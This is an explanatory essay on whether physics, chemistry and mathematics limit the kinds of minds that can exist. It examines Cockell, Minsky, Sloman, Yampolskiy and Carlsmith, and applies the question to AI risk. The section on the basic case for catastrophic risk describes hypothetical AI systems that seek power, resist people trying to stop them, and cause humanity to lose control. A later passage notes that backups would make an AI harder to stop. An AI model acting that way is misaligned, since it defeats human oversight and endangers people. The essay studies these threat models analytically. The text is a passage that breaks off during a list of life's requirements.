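# Do universal physical laws limit what kinds of intelligence can arise, and does that limit AI risk?

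## The claim and the terms it uses

The laws of physics appear to be the same throughout the universe. Some scientists conclude that life and minds elsewhere must resemble those we know, because the same laws create the same problems, which have few workable solutions. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control with catastrophic results. A common reason for this fear is that machine minds might differ from human minds in ways nobody can foresee. If universal laws allow only a few kinds of mind, the AI systems people could build would vary less than people with this fear assume, and might be less dangerous.

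A *constraint* is a fact that excludes some designs or outcomes. It may come from physics, mathematics, or the process that produces the design, such as natural selection or the training of a machine. The scientists who expect aliens to be familiar think the constraints on life and thought are tight.

### Life like ours and thought like ours

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, makes the claim about living things. In *The similarity of life across the universe* (2016), he proposed that life elsewhere would mirror life on Earth at every scale, from the movement of electrons that powers a cell to the way populations evolve and flocks fly. He allows for variety in the details, such as which amino acids make up a protein, and compares biochemistry to the many car bodies built around much the same engine. Hachette Book Group, summarizing his book *The Equations of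 Life* (2018), writes that explorers should not be surprised to find something like a ladybird eating something like an aphid on a distant planet.

A later review, *The Origin of Life and Cellular Systems*, bases the same expectation on three premises: the laws of physics and chemistry are universal, the periodic table is the same everywhere, and meteorites and other cosmic material carry organic molecules to Earth. The review also concedes that nobody knows whether a chemistry without carbon could support life.

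Many biologists have disagreed. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* quotes the French biologist Jacques Monod, who held that the living world is "compatible with first principles but not deducible from these principles". In his view, physics permits the life we have but doesn't require it. This is usually called *contingency*, meaning that an outcome depends on accidents of history that could have gone differently. Cockell instead stresses *convergence*, in which separate processes arrive at the same solution.

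An early version of the claim about minds comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that humans and aliens could hold a conversation, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and he argued that coping with those limits takes certain mental tools, including symbols for objects, causes and goals.

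Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, in which beings still care about survival and control over the physical world. Beings far past that stage might have concerns that we could not follow. This caveat makes it harder to take comfort from his arguments about AI, since the systems people fear most would be far past us.

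In a 2019 Nautilus extract from his book *Extraterrestrial Languages*, Daniel Oberhaus treats the two claims as analogous. Both rest on an inference from common constraints to common solutions, but either could be true without the other. A creature with cells, wings and carbon chemistry might have thoughts that no human could understand, and a machine with no biology might count and plan much as we do.

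S. G. Djorgovski, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, suspects that imagined aliens resemble life on Earth because humans imagine them. In *Imagining the Alien*, Djorgovski (2025) surveys examples from the Greek gods to the bat-winged Moon people of an 1835 newspaper hoax and *The War of the Worlds*, and finds that nearly all of them draw on human history and earthly animals. He thinks real aliens may have forms unlike anything on this planet and may be incomprehensible to us. He grants that mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be truly universal, but disagrees with Cockell and Minsky about how much follows from that. He also describes AI as "effectively an alien intelligence on this planet", which might teach us something about other alien intelligences.

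### The space of possible minds

The rival to Minsky's picture began with a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, "The structure of the space of possible minds". Ball (2022), who quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds*, reports that Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Adults differ from infants, chimpanzees differ from mice, and two identical computers differ as soon as they run different programs. Sloman wrote that the space of possible minds has many divisions and "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He proposed to map it by listing what different minds can and cannot do, then explaining what gives each its abilities.

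The *space of possible minds*, Sloman's phrase, is the set of all systems that could think. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the animals and people of Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI anyone might build.

While Sloman cared about the structure of this space, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew attention to its size. First Things' *Singin’ the Android Blues* quotes his best-known remark on the subject, from the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias descend from common ancestors and still share some molecular machinery, whereas two AI designs need not share any ancestors or parts.

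Yudkowsky's map of the space of possible minds has a tiny circle for humans inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, with minds of every other kind filling the rest. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives an example in which designing a mind involves a billion choices, each between two options. This allows 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 300 million digits. A single exception among them would refute the claim that *every* possible AI has a given property, so that claim is much more likely to be wrong than the claim that *some* possible AI has it.

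Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to describe this picture mathematically in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). He starts from materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. If that is right, he argues, software could in principle simulate any human or animal mind accurately, and one can treat every mind as a program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number, so every mind has its own number. He then imagines a mind whose favourite number is *N*. Copying it and changing the favourite to *N* + 1 gives a new mind, and one can repeat this without end, so the set of minds is infinite. It is also countable, meaning that one could list its members in order, because each mind has a different whole number.

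The proof shows that there are infinitely many possible minds, but not that they differ much. It counts a mind that likes 7 and a mind that likes 8 as two minds, so it would still hold if all possible minds were otherwise copies of the same person. Yampolskiy's other arguments address variety. Human minds, about 100 billion in all of history, have nearly identical bodies and brains and make up a finite part of an infinite list. Each human mind also has only a finite number of possible states. The list contains minds with vastly more, and Yampolskiy concludes that no human could ever fully understand those. He adds a physical condition, that a program is not a mind until something runs it. The list of programs has no largest member, but the list of minds that could actually run may well have one, at whatever limit physics sets on computation.

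### A working definition of intelligence

When an imaginary critic in his essay demands a precise definition of intelligence, Minsky refuses to give one. He uses the word in its usual sense, the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. But he insists that the problems be new. Coral animals build on a larger scale than the builders of the Pyramids did, without any of them working anything out. Flight took something like a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people achieved it in hundreds of person-years. An oriole inherits the machinery for building its nest but can't use it to solve a different sort of problem.

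*Intelligence* here means the ability to solve hard problems, including new ones. This definition is rough, and Yampolskiy points out that no universal test of intelligence exists and that measures such as IQ tests are heavily biased against anything non-human. But a rough definition is enough for the arguments about AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, makes one of the most careful of these arguments in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He uses *intelligence* for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, and remarks that "very little will rest on the term". The arguments depend on what a system can do, so they don't require settling whether it is conscious or whether a bacterium has a trace of mind.

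The definition slightly biases the question because it guarantees some resemblance between intelligent beings. Minsky says that if nobody can explain how a thing's intelligence is similar to ours, it makes no sense to use the same word for it. That test excludes stones and storms, and it would also exclude any mind so odd that we could not tell what problems it was solving. The definition requires intelligent beings to resemble each other in what they can do, but it does not require them to be made of the same things or want the same things.

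### Five ways of being alien

"Alien" needs more care than "intelligent" because people use it for several unrelated things. Yampolskiy sorts minds by their design, knowledge, embodiment, abilities and goals. We can similarly distinguish minds that are alien in their substrate, design, concepts, goals or capability. A *radically alien* mind is unlike ours in one of these respects, and the phrase means little unless we say which one.

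*Substrate* is the physical material in which a living thing or a mind is realised. The clearest illustration is an upload, an accurate software simulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one, but it would run on computer chips, a material very different from living tissue, and would still have that person's memories, opinions and wishes, at least at first.

Design is how a mind's parts fit together and operate. Yampolskiy describes minds that can examine and improve their own algorithms. People can improve through study and practice, but nobody can inspect the wiring of their own cortex and change it.

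A mind's concepts are the categories in which it describes the world. Minsky's critic asks about aliens who perceive a scene as one continuous flow, with no separate things in it. Minsky doubts that such a mind could learn much from experience. Even if he is right, the example illustrates how a mind with alien concepts would see the world differently from us, though its body might be ordinary.

Minds can also differ in their goals, meaning what they try to bring about. Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose goal changes at random, and another that has no final goals and so has little motivation to accomplish anything. Either might share all our concepts, and know exactly what a hospital is for, without caring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which implies that this kind of mismatch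 is always possible.

Capability is how much a mind can do, and how fast. Carlsmith compares the speeds of biological and computer hardware. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second, while optical signals travel at 300 million, about a million times faster. These are component speeds, and a fast clock does not make a machine intelligent. But an upload that ran a thousand times faster than the brain it came from would do more than eighty years of thinking in a month, even though its design, concepts and goals would still be human.

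An animal that people had bred or engineered to be far more intelligent than themselves would also combine the familiar and the alien, with a familiar substrate and an alien capability. Cockell's ladybird would be familiar in its chemistry and shape, but we could not infer anything from that about the minds of whatever else lived on its planet. Cockell's claim is about substrate and bodily design, while Minsky's is mostly about concepts and partly about design. Minsky expects every intelligent being to have goals, but he does not say which ones.

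### The basic case for catastrophic risk

The basic worry about AI is that a very capable system will be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or people in general want. Carlsmith sets out the argument in six steps. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some of the systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage. Fifth, the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control of its future. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe,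 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The fourth step relies on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a system good at strategy has a reason to acquire it and to resist people who try to stop it. Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

Two of the five kinds of alienness matter to this argument, capability and goals. If AI systems could never get far ahead of people in capability, people would have a good chance of stopping the ones that went wrong. The size of the space of possible minds is relevant to goals. Yudkowsky reasons that humans occupy a tiny corner of that space, so we should expect many different AI designs, and that this is dangerous. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects AI systems to occupy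 only a small corner too, because in practice they differ much more in the data they learn from than in their basic method.

Carlsmith's version assumes less than Yudkowsky's. A misaligned system's goals have to conflict with ours, but they don't have to be strange. Two people who want the same house have ordinary goals that conflict. The system doesn't have to be a machine either. Carlsmith says that the case for caution about creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, including human ones, although the speed and size of computers are among his reasons for expecting a large gap in capability. The step about power depends on a similarity between minds, because it assumes that agents with quite different objectives would seek the same means.

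## What a law limiting minds would have to show

Cockell and Minsky were arguing about aliens. Getting from claims like theirs to a conclusion about AI risk takes several more steps, which are easier to assess as numbered premises:

1. The same laws of nature bind organisms and machines everywhere.
2. Those laws leave only a narrow range of minds.
3. Any AI that people could build lies in that range.
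4. Minds in that range are not catastrophically dangerous.

Therefore, the risk of catastrophe from AI is limited.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, writes that physics constrains intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". But the same laws govern plants and people, so this premise alone doesn't show how much minds can vary.

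### Narrow in what respect?

The argument is valid only if "narrow" in premise 2 and "not dangerous" in premise 4 concern the same way in which minds can be alien. Suppose a chemist proved that every mind must be made of either carbon compounds or silicon. The range of minds would then be narrow in substrate, but this gives no reason to believe premise 4, that no mind in that range is catastrophically dangerous. Premise 4 sounds more plausible if the range is narrow in goals, so that every mind in it wants roughly what people want, but the chemist has shown nothing about goals. Premise 2 could be true about substrate and premise 4 true about goals, and the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

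A law that narrows the range of goals minds can have limits AI risk only if it rules out dangerous goals. If a law of nature made every intelligent being seek as much power as it could get, minds would hardly differ in their goals, and all of them would be dangerous.

A weaker version of the argument avoids claiming that every mind in the range is safe. It holds only that natural laws exclude some designs, and that this makes catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on which designs the laws exclude. Let *D* be a catastrophe, and let *E* be the event that people build one of the designs that, unknown to them, a law excludes. Someone who learns of the law should change their estimate of the risk from P(*D*) to

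P(*D* | not *E*) = [P(*D*) − P(*E*) × P(*D* | *E*)] / [1 − P(*E*)].

A law that rules out some designs lowers the estimated risk only if those designs were more dangerous than the average design people might have built. This assumes that people who would have built an excluded design choose among the remaining ones in the same proportions as everyone else.

In a made-up example, the overall risk is 10%, and there is a 20% chance that people would have built one of the designs the law excludes. If those designs carried a 30% risk, learning of the law cuts the overall risk to 5%. If they carried a 5% risk, the overall risk rises to about 11%, because the law has removed some of the safer options. If nobody would have built them anyway, the risk stays at 10%. A law could therefore exclude nearly all of Arbital's 2^1,000,000,000 designs without making anyone safer. The number of designs a law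 excludes matters much less than whether people were likely to build them.

### Four senses of "possible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten ordinary statements that use words like "cannot" and are true for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. You can't leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

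Claims about which minds "can" exist are ambiguous in a similar way. At least four senses matter here:

| Sense | What it requires | An example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Consistency with the laws of logic | A mind that has exactly one goal and also has two |
| Physically possible | Consistency with the laws of nature | A mind whose parts signal each other faster than light |
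| Reachable by evolution | A line of ancestors that could all survive and reproduce | A mind on silicon chips, unless something else evolves first and builds it |
| Reachable by engineering or training | Methods, data and resources that the builders have | At present, an accurate software copy of a human brain |

The definitions of logical and physical possibility are the standard ones in philosophy, as given by Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner. Anything physically possible is also logically possible, and anything evolution or engineering can produce is physically possible. But the products of evolution and engineering only partly overlap. Engineers routinely build wheels, which evolution has hardly ever produced, but they can't yet build a housefly.

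Evolution can also miss a form for reasons unrelated to physics. Philosophy News, summarizing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says a living thing might be biologically impossible because it breaks a law of biology, if any exist, or because past events prevented it from evolving. An ancestor that died out leaves no descendants, however well they would have done, but engineers can return to an abandoned idea or start again with new materials.

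Premise 3 is trivially true if the limit is physical, because any AI that people build will obey the laws of physics. But if the limit is only on what evolution can produce, premise 3 is doubtful, because people can build AI without evolving it. If no animal has ever had a certain kind of mind, that may be because brains have to grow from a single cell, run on food, and be useful at every stage of their evolution, and none of these conditions applies to a data centre.

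Defenders of the argument therefore face a trade-off. If they appeal to physical limits, premise 3 follows automatically, but premise 2 is hard to support, because physics allows everything that has ever lived and much more. If they appeal to limits on evolution, they can support premise 2 with many cases of convergence, but they then need a further argument that engineering or training is subject to the same limits. Such an argument may exist in some cases, because machine training, like natural selection, makes many small changes and keeps those that improve performance. A limit that comes from searching in small steps might apply to both, while a limit that comes from metabolism would not.

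Engineering limits have a different weakness, because they may stop holding as technology improves. Nobody can yet fly from London to New York in under an hour, but future aircraft might make it possible. Similarly, the limits of current training methods might be a good reason to expect little danger from this year's systems, but not from systems built with other methods in twenty years.

### Physical and mathematical limits

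Some limits on minds come from mathematics rather than physics. Scharf and Witkowski (2023) sort the limits on computation into three kinds in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*. Limits of space and time include the speed of light and noise, which corrupts stored information. Hardware limits depend on the computing material and the available energy. Mathematical limits, which Scharf and Witkowski call "not strictly physical", concern what any procedure can compute and how many steps it needs. Both authors expect all three to apply to living things and technology. Sandberg also separates "software limits" from the physical limits he calculates.

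Ten bits of memory have 2^10, or 1,024, possible states, so a device with only ten bits can't have a separate state for each of 1,025 objects. This limit is mathematical, and no discovery in physics could change it. But the number of bits that fit in a cubic centimetre depends on the sizes and energies of particles, which physicists had to find out by experiment.

Philosophers commonly hold that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. Many think the laws of nature could have been different, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that others deny this. If the common view is right, a mathematical limit on minds would hold under any physics, even if our current theories were replaced. A limit derived from a physical theory might not hold if that theory turned out to be wrong.

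A mathematical limit applies only where the theorem's assumptions hold. A proof that no procedure can solve every instance of a problem exactly doesn't rule out a procedure that solves most instances well enough, which may be all a dangerous system needs.

### An example: the speed of light

The speed of light sets a calculable limit on how often a mind can integrate its parts, if integration requires the two parts farthest apart to exchange signals and wait for the reply before going on. Light travels about 299,792 kilometres a second, so a signal would take at least about 85 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter of about 12,742 kilometres and return. A mind the size of the Earth could therefore integrate its parts at most about 12 times a second. For a mind of width *L*, the limit is *c*/2*L* exchanges a second, where *c* is the speed of light.

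A better layout can reduce the delay a little, but none can remove it. If every part sent signals to a hub at the Earth's centre and waited for a reply, the delay would be about 42 milliseconds, which would limit each part to about 24 exchanges a second.

This limit applies everywhere, to brains and machines alike, and it rules out a planet-sized mind that thinks as a single unit a million times a second. A mind that exchanged signals across its whole width that often could be at most 150 metres wide.

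But 150 metres is the size of a large building, and a mind running at human speed could be far larger. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and calculates that a similar mind at that speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays began to slow it down. By the same reasoning, an upload running a thousand times faster could be 30 kilometres across.

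Sandberg also suggests that minds could be even larger if divided into modules. In the human brain, local circuits handle most of perception and movement quickly, and slower systems step in to regulate them. A huge mind with more such levels could do most of its work locally and still be unified at the top level.

The limit becomes severe at astronomical distances. In Nautilus' *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?*, the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin notes that a signal could cross a human brain roughly two trillion times in a lifetime, and he uses that number as a benchmark for other minds. He concludes that minds as complex as ours are unlikely to exist on scales much larger than a star, because they would not yet have had time to do anything.

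None of this has much bearing on AI risk. The delay doesn't rule out a small, fast mind, or a million of them working together, and it doesn't restrict what any mind wants. Slowly integrated systems can also be powerful. Armies and multinational companies coordinate their parts far less often than 12 times a second, yet they can do enormous harm. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI systems to be the size of a planet. Under the formula for updating the risk, excluding such minds barely changes the estimate, because almost nobody was going to build them.

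### Does an empty region mean an impossible mind?

The limit on signal speed follows from a thoroughly tested physical law. Other proposed limits rest on the inference that if nobody has ever observed a certain kind of mind, perhaps no such mind can exist. In *Cognition spaces*, Ricard Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) map which kinds of cognition exist and try to explain the gaps, which makes their paper a good test of that inference. They define cognition broadly, as the capacity to sense, process and act on information, so even a bacterium has a little of it.

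Solé and colleagues use a method from biology, in which researchers choose a few traits as axes, place known organisms along them, and see which combinations occur. They draw three such spaces. The first mostly covers systems without neurons, including bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are tiny robots made of living animal cells. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development in forming the system.

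The second space covers animals with nervous systems, along with robots and other artificial agents. Its axes are computational complexity, the strength of interactions between agents, and agency. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interactions. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and the animals.

The third space describes pairings of a person with an AI system. In the text, its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of exchange between the two. The figure caption lists the human's cognitive complexity in place of control, so it isn't entirely clear what a position in the space means.

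All three spaces have clusters separated by large empty regions, and Solé and colleagues give several possible causes for the empty regions. Physics or chemistry may forbid a combination of traits, or a system with that combination may be unstable. Evolution may never have produced the combination, because natural selection modifies existing organisms and favours designs that save energy and suit a particular way of life. Engineers may not have built it, because laboratories favour familiar materials, timescales and methods of control. The traits on the axes may also depend on each other, so some combinations are hard to achieve. Only some of these causes would also rule out a future AI with the missing combination.

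Solé and colleagues write that the large empty regions in the space of organisms without neurons "do not indicate impossible forms of cognition". They regard much of that space as room for new designs, especially ones that combine living matter with artificial structures. In their closing discussion, however, they describe the gaps in all three spaces as "reflections of deep constraints and trade-offs". Both statements could be true, since a deep constraint on evolution need not constrain engineers. But the map cannot show which gaps are due to constraints on evolution alone and which are due to constraints that also apply to engineers.

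The maps also have no scale. They place systems relative to each other, so an empty region that looks large has no measured size, and different axes could shrink or remove it.

Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have already filled one of the gaps in the human–AI space. For most of AI's history, the region combining high cognitive complexity with rich conversation was largely empty. Anyone who had concluded from this that such systems were impossible would have been wrong.

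The gap in agency looks more relevant to AI risk, but Solé and colleagues define agency in an unusual way, as how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. An animal may die if it makes bad choices, but a computer program can be paused, copied or restarted whatever it does, so it has low agency in this sense even if it makes excellent plans. By this definition, an AI with secure backups on a thousand computers would have less agency than one with no backups, although it would be harder to stop. The gap therefore gives little reassurance that AI systems won't plan well or pursue power. It also doesn't come from a law of physics, since Solé and colleagues attribute it to how people design artificial systems.

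Failing to find a kind of mind is stronger evidence that it is impossible if the search was thorough. If it is impossible, the chance of never observing it is 100%. If it is possible, but the search had a 95% chance of missing it, then failing to find it should raise the odds that it is impossible by only about 5%. If the search had only a 1% chance of missing it, the odds should rise a hundredfold. Natural selection has operated for billions of years, so a kind of mind missing from every lineage is some evidence of a limit on evolution. People have been building AI for less than a century, so its absence from AI is weaker evidence of a limit on what they can build.

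An absence of evidence doesn't establish possibility either. John Norton's *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* holds that the possible is what our evidence positively allows and the necessary is what it compels. By that standard, we can't conclude that a kind of mind is forbidden merely because we haven't found one, or that it is possible merely because we can imagine it. This applies equally to people who fear strange minds and to those who doubt such minds could exist.

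### Tests for a proposed constraint

A constraint has to pass four tests before it can support a reassuring conclusion about AI.

**The law must be universal.** Many apparent limits on thought apply only to one material, so engineers could avoid them by using another. Scharf and Witkowski point out that silicon chips presumably can't compute above about 1,410°C, where silicon melts, but a mechanical computer made of tungsten could work at up to 3,422°C.

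**The law must apply to designed systems.** Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* discusses whether thermodynamics limits neuron-based intelligence in every animal. Even if it does, computers have no neurons, so someone would still have to show that the same limit applies to chips, and at what level.

**To bear on catastrophic risk, a law must restrict capability or goals.** A proof that all intelligent beings must use numbers would show a limit only on their concepts. It would bear on risk only if someone could also show that beings who share our concepts tend to share our goals, or are easier for us to understand and control.

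**The limit must be low enough to matter.** Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond computer would collapse under its own weight if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres. That physical limit still allows a computer about one and a half times as wide as the Earth. Human brains exist, so no law of nature can rule out human-level intelligence. A useful limit on capability would therefore have to lie above that level but below the point at which AI systems could overpower people. That point might not be far above human ability if many copies could work together.

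## What physics rules out for living things

In *The laws of life*, Cockell (2017) makes the most detailed case that physics leaves life few options. He starts with whole animals and works down to the particles inside their cells, and at each level he finds organisms relying on the same few solutions. A law of physics could produce that pattern by forbidding the alternatives, in which case engineers can't build them either. Or it could just make the alternatives worse for an animal in its usual surroundings. Natural selection would then tend to remove them, but one might be ideal for an engineer working in other conditions.

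### Wings and wheels

Every wing has to obey the equation for lift:

lift = ½ × *ρ* × *v*² × *S* × *C*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* is the wing's speed through it, *S* is the wing's area, and *C* is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A winged animal stays in the air only if the lift matches its weight. Many insects are so bulky that a well-shaped wing isn't enough, and Cockell describes one technique they use, called clap and fling. The insect claps its wings together on the back stroke, which forces out the air between them and adds thrust. It then flings them apart, and air rushes into the gap and improves the lift. Birds and insects evolved wings separately, and Cockell thinks convergence is "often just a biologist's way of saying convergence via physical laws".

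The equation rules out a heavy animal flying slowly on tiny wings in thin air, but it rules out little else. In air four times as dense, the same animal could fly at the same speed with a quarter of the wing area, and a balloon can stay up without wings.

For wheels, Cockell relies on a 1983 paper by the anatomist Michael LaBarbera, who asked why animals don't have them. A wheel can't climb an obstacle taller than its own radius unless something lifts it. Suppose a wheel of radius *r* carries a weight *W* and meets a step of height *h*. The horizontal push at the axle needed to start it climbing is

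*F* = *W* × √(2*rh* − *h*²) / (*r* − *h*).

Pushing a wheel over a step one tenth as high as its radius takes a force of about half the wheel's weight. A step half as high as the radius takes 1.7 times the weight, and the force needed grows without limit as the step's height approaches the full radius. Small animals would have the most trouble with wheels, because ground that looks smooth to a person is full of bumps that are high relative to an ant. Sand and wet soil also slow wheels down. Cockell concludes that evolution on other planets would favour legs too, because of physics rather than an evolutionary accident.

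But this physics makes wheels worse only on rough ground. According to Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* (1993), LaBarbera thought that organisms had evolved to use rotation wherever it was a feasible way to travel. For example, one small crustacean on the beaches of Panama can't walk out of water, so it curls up and somersaults backwards over the hard sand. The article also gives LaBarbera's figures for swimming and flying, in which a flapping, flexible fin or wing can reach 96% efficiency, compared with about 60% for ship propellers and about 80% for aircraft propellers. Shipbuilders use propellers anyway because an engine can easily turn a shaft.

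Wheels also pose an anatomical problem for animals. Wolchover, writing for Live Science, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on the difficulty of supplying a freely rotating organ with blood vessels and nerves that don't get tied in knots. A steel wheel needs neither, and people could build roads where the ground was unsuitable for wheels.

### Proteins, carbon and energy

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells mostly use 20 kinds. A chain of 200 therefore has 20^200, or about 10^260, possible sequences. Yet sections of proteins fold into very few shapes, which Cockell lists as a helix, a pleated sheet and two ways of combining them. One explanation is that early life found a few folds that worked and kept them. Cockell calls this historical explanation compelling but leans towards a physical one, that a chain tends to settle into its lowest-energy state and only a few arrangements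 are stable.

We can't settle the matter from known proteins alone. The possible sequences far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so life can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein called Top7, whose overall fold had never been found in nature. It consists of the usual helices and sheets, which supports Cockell's claim about the parts, but it also shows that evolution hadn't used every way of arranging them. A few parts can also make very different products, since muscle, spider silk and digestive enzymes all use the same few shapes.

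Hundreds of amino acids exist in nature, but life generally uses a set of 20. Those 20 cover a broad range of sizes, charges and degrees of water-repellence, which suggests that chance alone didn't pick them. If so, another set might work less well, but no physical law rules it out. A few organisms use one or two extra amino acids.

Carbon is the strongest of his examples. The Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics, makes electrons fill an atom in successive layers, and this determines the atom's size and how it reacts. Silicon is directly below carbon in the periodic table and also forms four bonds, but it has an extra layer of electrons and is larger. The consequences are severe. Petkowski, Bains and Seager (2020), in *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life*, list the energy needed to break each kind of bond, in kilojoules per mole:

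| | To another atom of the same element | To oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 346 | 358 |
| Silicon | 222 | 452 |

Carbon bonds to itself about as strongly as it bonds to oxygen, so long carbon chains can survive where oxygen is present. Silicon bonds to oxygen twice as strongly as to itself, and it tends to end up as rock where there is oxygen or water. Disilane, the silicon counterpart of the gas ethane, bursts into flame in air at 0°C, while ethane can mix with oxygen at 200°C without reacting. Petkowski and colleagues conclude that life whose molecules have silicon-only skeletons is "almost certainly impossible".

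They are more open to silicon in a supporting role. It could be a rare ingredient for life in water and a common one for life in sulfuric acid, where more silicon compounds are stable. No known organism naturally bonds silicon to anything except oxygen. But researchers have evolved a bacterial protein in the laboratory to join silicon to carbon, so living things could carry out at least some of this chemistry.

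Silicon is an excellent material for computers, even though it suits life poorly. The case against silicon life rests on how molecules dissolve, meet and react, whereas in a chip electrons move through a solid crystal. The strong bond with oxygen that turns silicon into rock also gives chipmakers a stable insulating layer.

The last of Cockell's levels is energy. Cells take electrons from food, or from substances such as hydrogen or iron, and pass them along a membrane to an acceptor such as oxygen. As they move, the electrons give up energy that pumps protons across the membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme called ATP synthase, turning parts of it like a wheel. This rotation drives the production of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. A human body makes about 1.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP every second in this way.

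Cockell expects life anywhere to get its energy from electrons, because the alternatives are much harder to use. Nuclear fusion takes too much energy to start, life doesn't seem able to tap fission readily, and ionising radiation damages most molecules. He is less insistent that life must use protons, since some organisms on Earth use sodium ions instead. The obstacles to using nuclear energy apply to cells, but no physical law forbids nuclear power in general. People have generated electricity from fission since the 1950s, and computers can run on it.

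### Convergence, contingency and a single family tree

Cockell grants that nobody knows how much physics limits what evolution can produce. He calls his view a hypothesis and thinks a proper test may require a second, independent example of life.

Biologists have argued over the same question using the only example they have, life on Earth. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought it would turn out differently every time and would probably never again produce anything like us, because luck had largely decided which of those animals left descendants. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the same fossils Gould had used, came to nearly the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of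 pages of examples of convergence and argued that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once life had a suitable planet, though he suspected that such planets are rare.

The best-known evidence for Conway Morris's view is the eye. Octopuses and vertebrates both have a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most a simple light detector. There is evidence of convergence in intelligence too. Crows and apes can both use tools to solve problems, even though their lineages split about 300 million years ago and their brains have quite different layouts.

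The best evidence for Gould's view may be an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell. All twelve soon evolved larger cells and faster growth, much as Conway Morris would have expected. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount and colleagues could restart the population from different points in its past, as Gould had only imagined doing. The ability evolved again only from later samples, which suggests that it depended on an earlier mutation that had no obvious effect at the time.

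All this evidence comes from one family tree. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited some of the same genes for building eyes, so even the textbook case of convergence isn't fully independent. The problem is worse for chemistry. Wings evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which makes four cases, but if every species uses ATP because a single ancestor did, that is only one case. How widespread carbon and electron use are therefore gives little support to Cockell's claims about them, which have to rest on the chemistry. Even well-established physics may leave much undecided. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) makes the general point that such constraints are not enough to determine how a living system is put together, because that also depends on how its parts interact.

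### Weird life

In 2007, a committee of the US National Research Council tried to work out which requirements of life are general and which are peculiar to Earth. NASA had asked for the study because it wanted its missions to recognise alien life if they came across any. The National Research Council's *The Limits of Organic Life in Planetary Systems* (2007), often called the "weird life" report, lists four requirements, starting with the most certain:

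1. a thermodynamic disequilibrium, which means a source of usable energy;
2. an environment in which atoms, especially carbon and hydrogen, can stay joined by covalent bonds;
3. a liquid;
4. a molecular system that can support Darwinian evolution.

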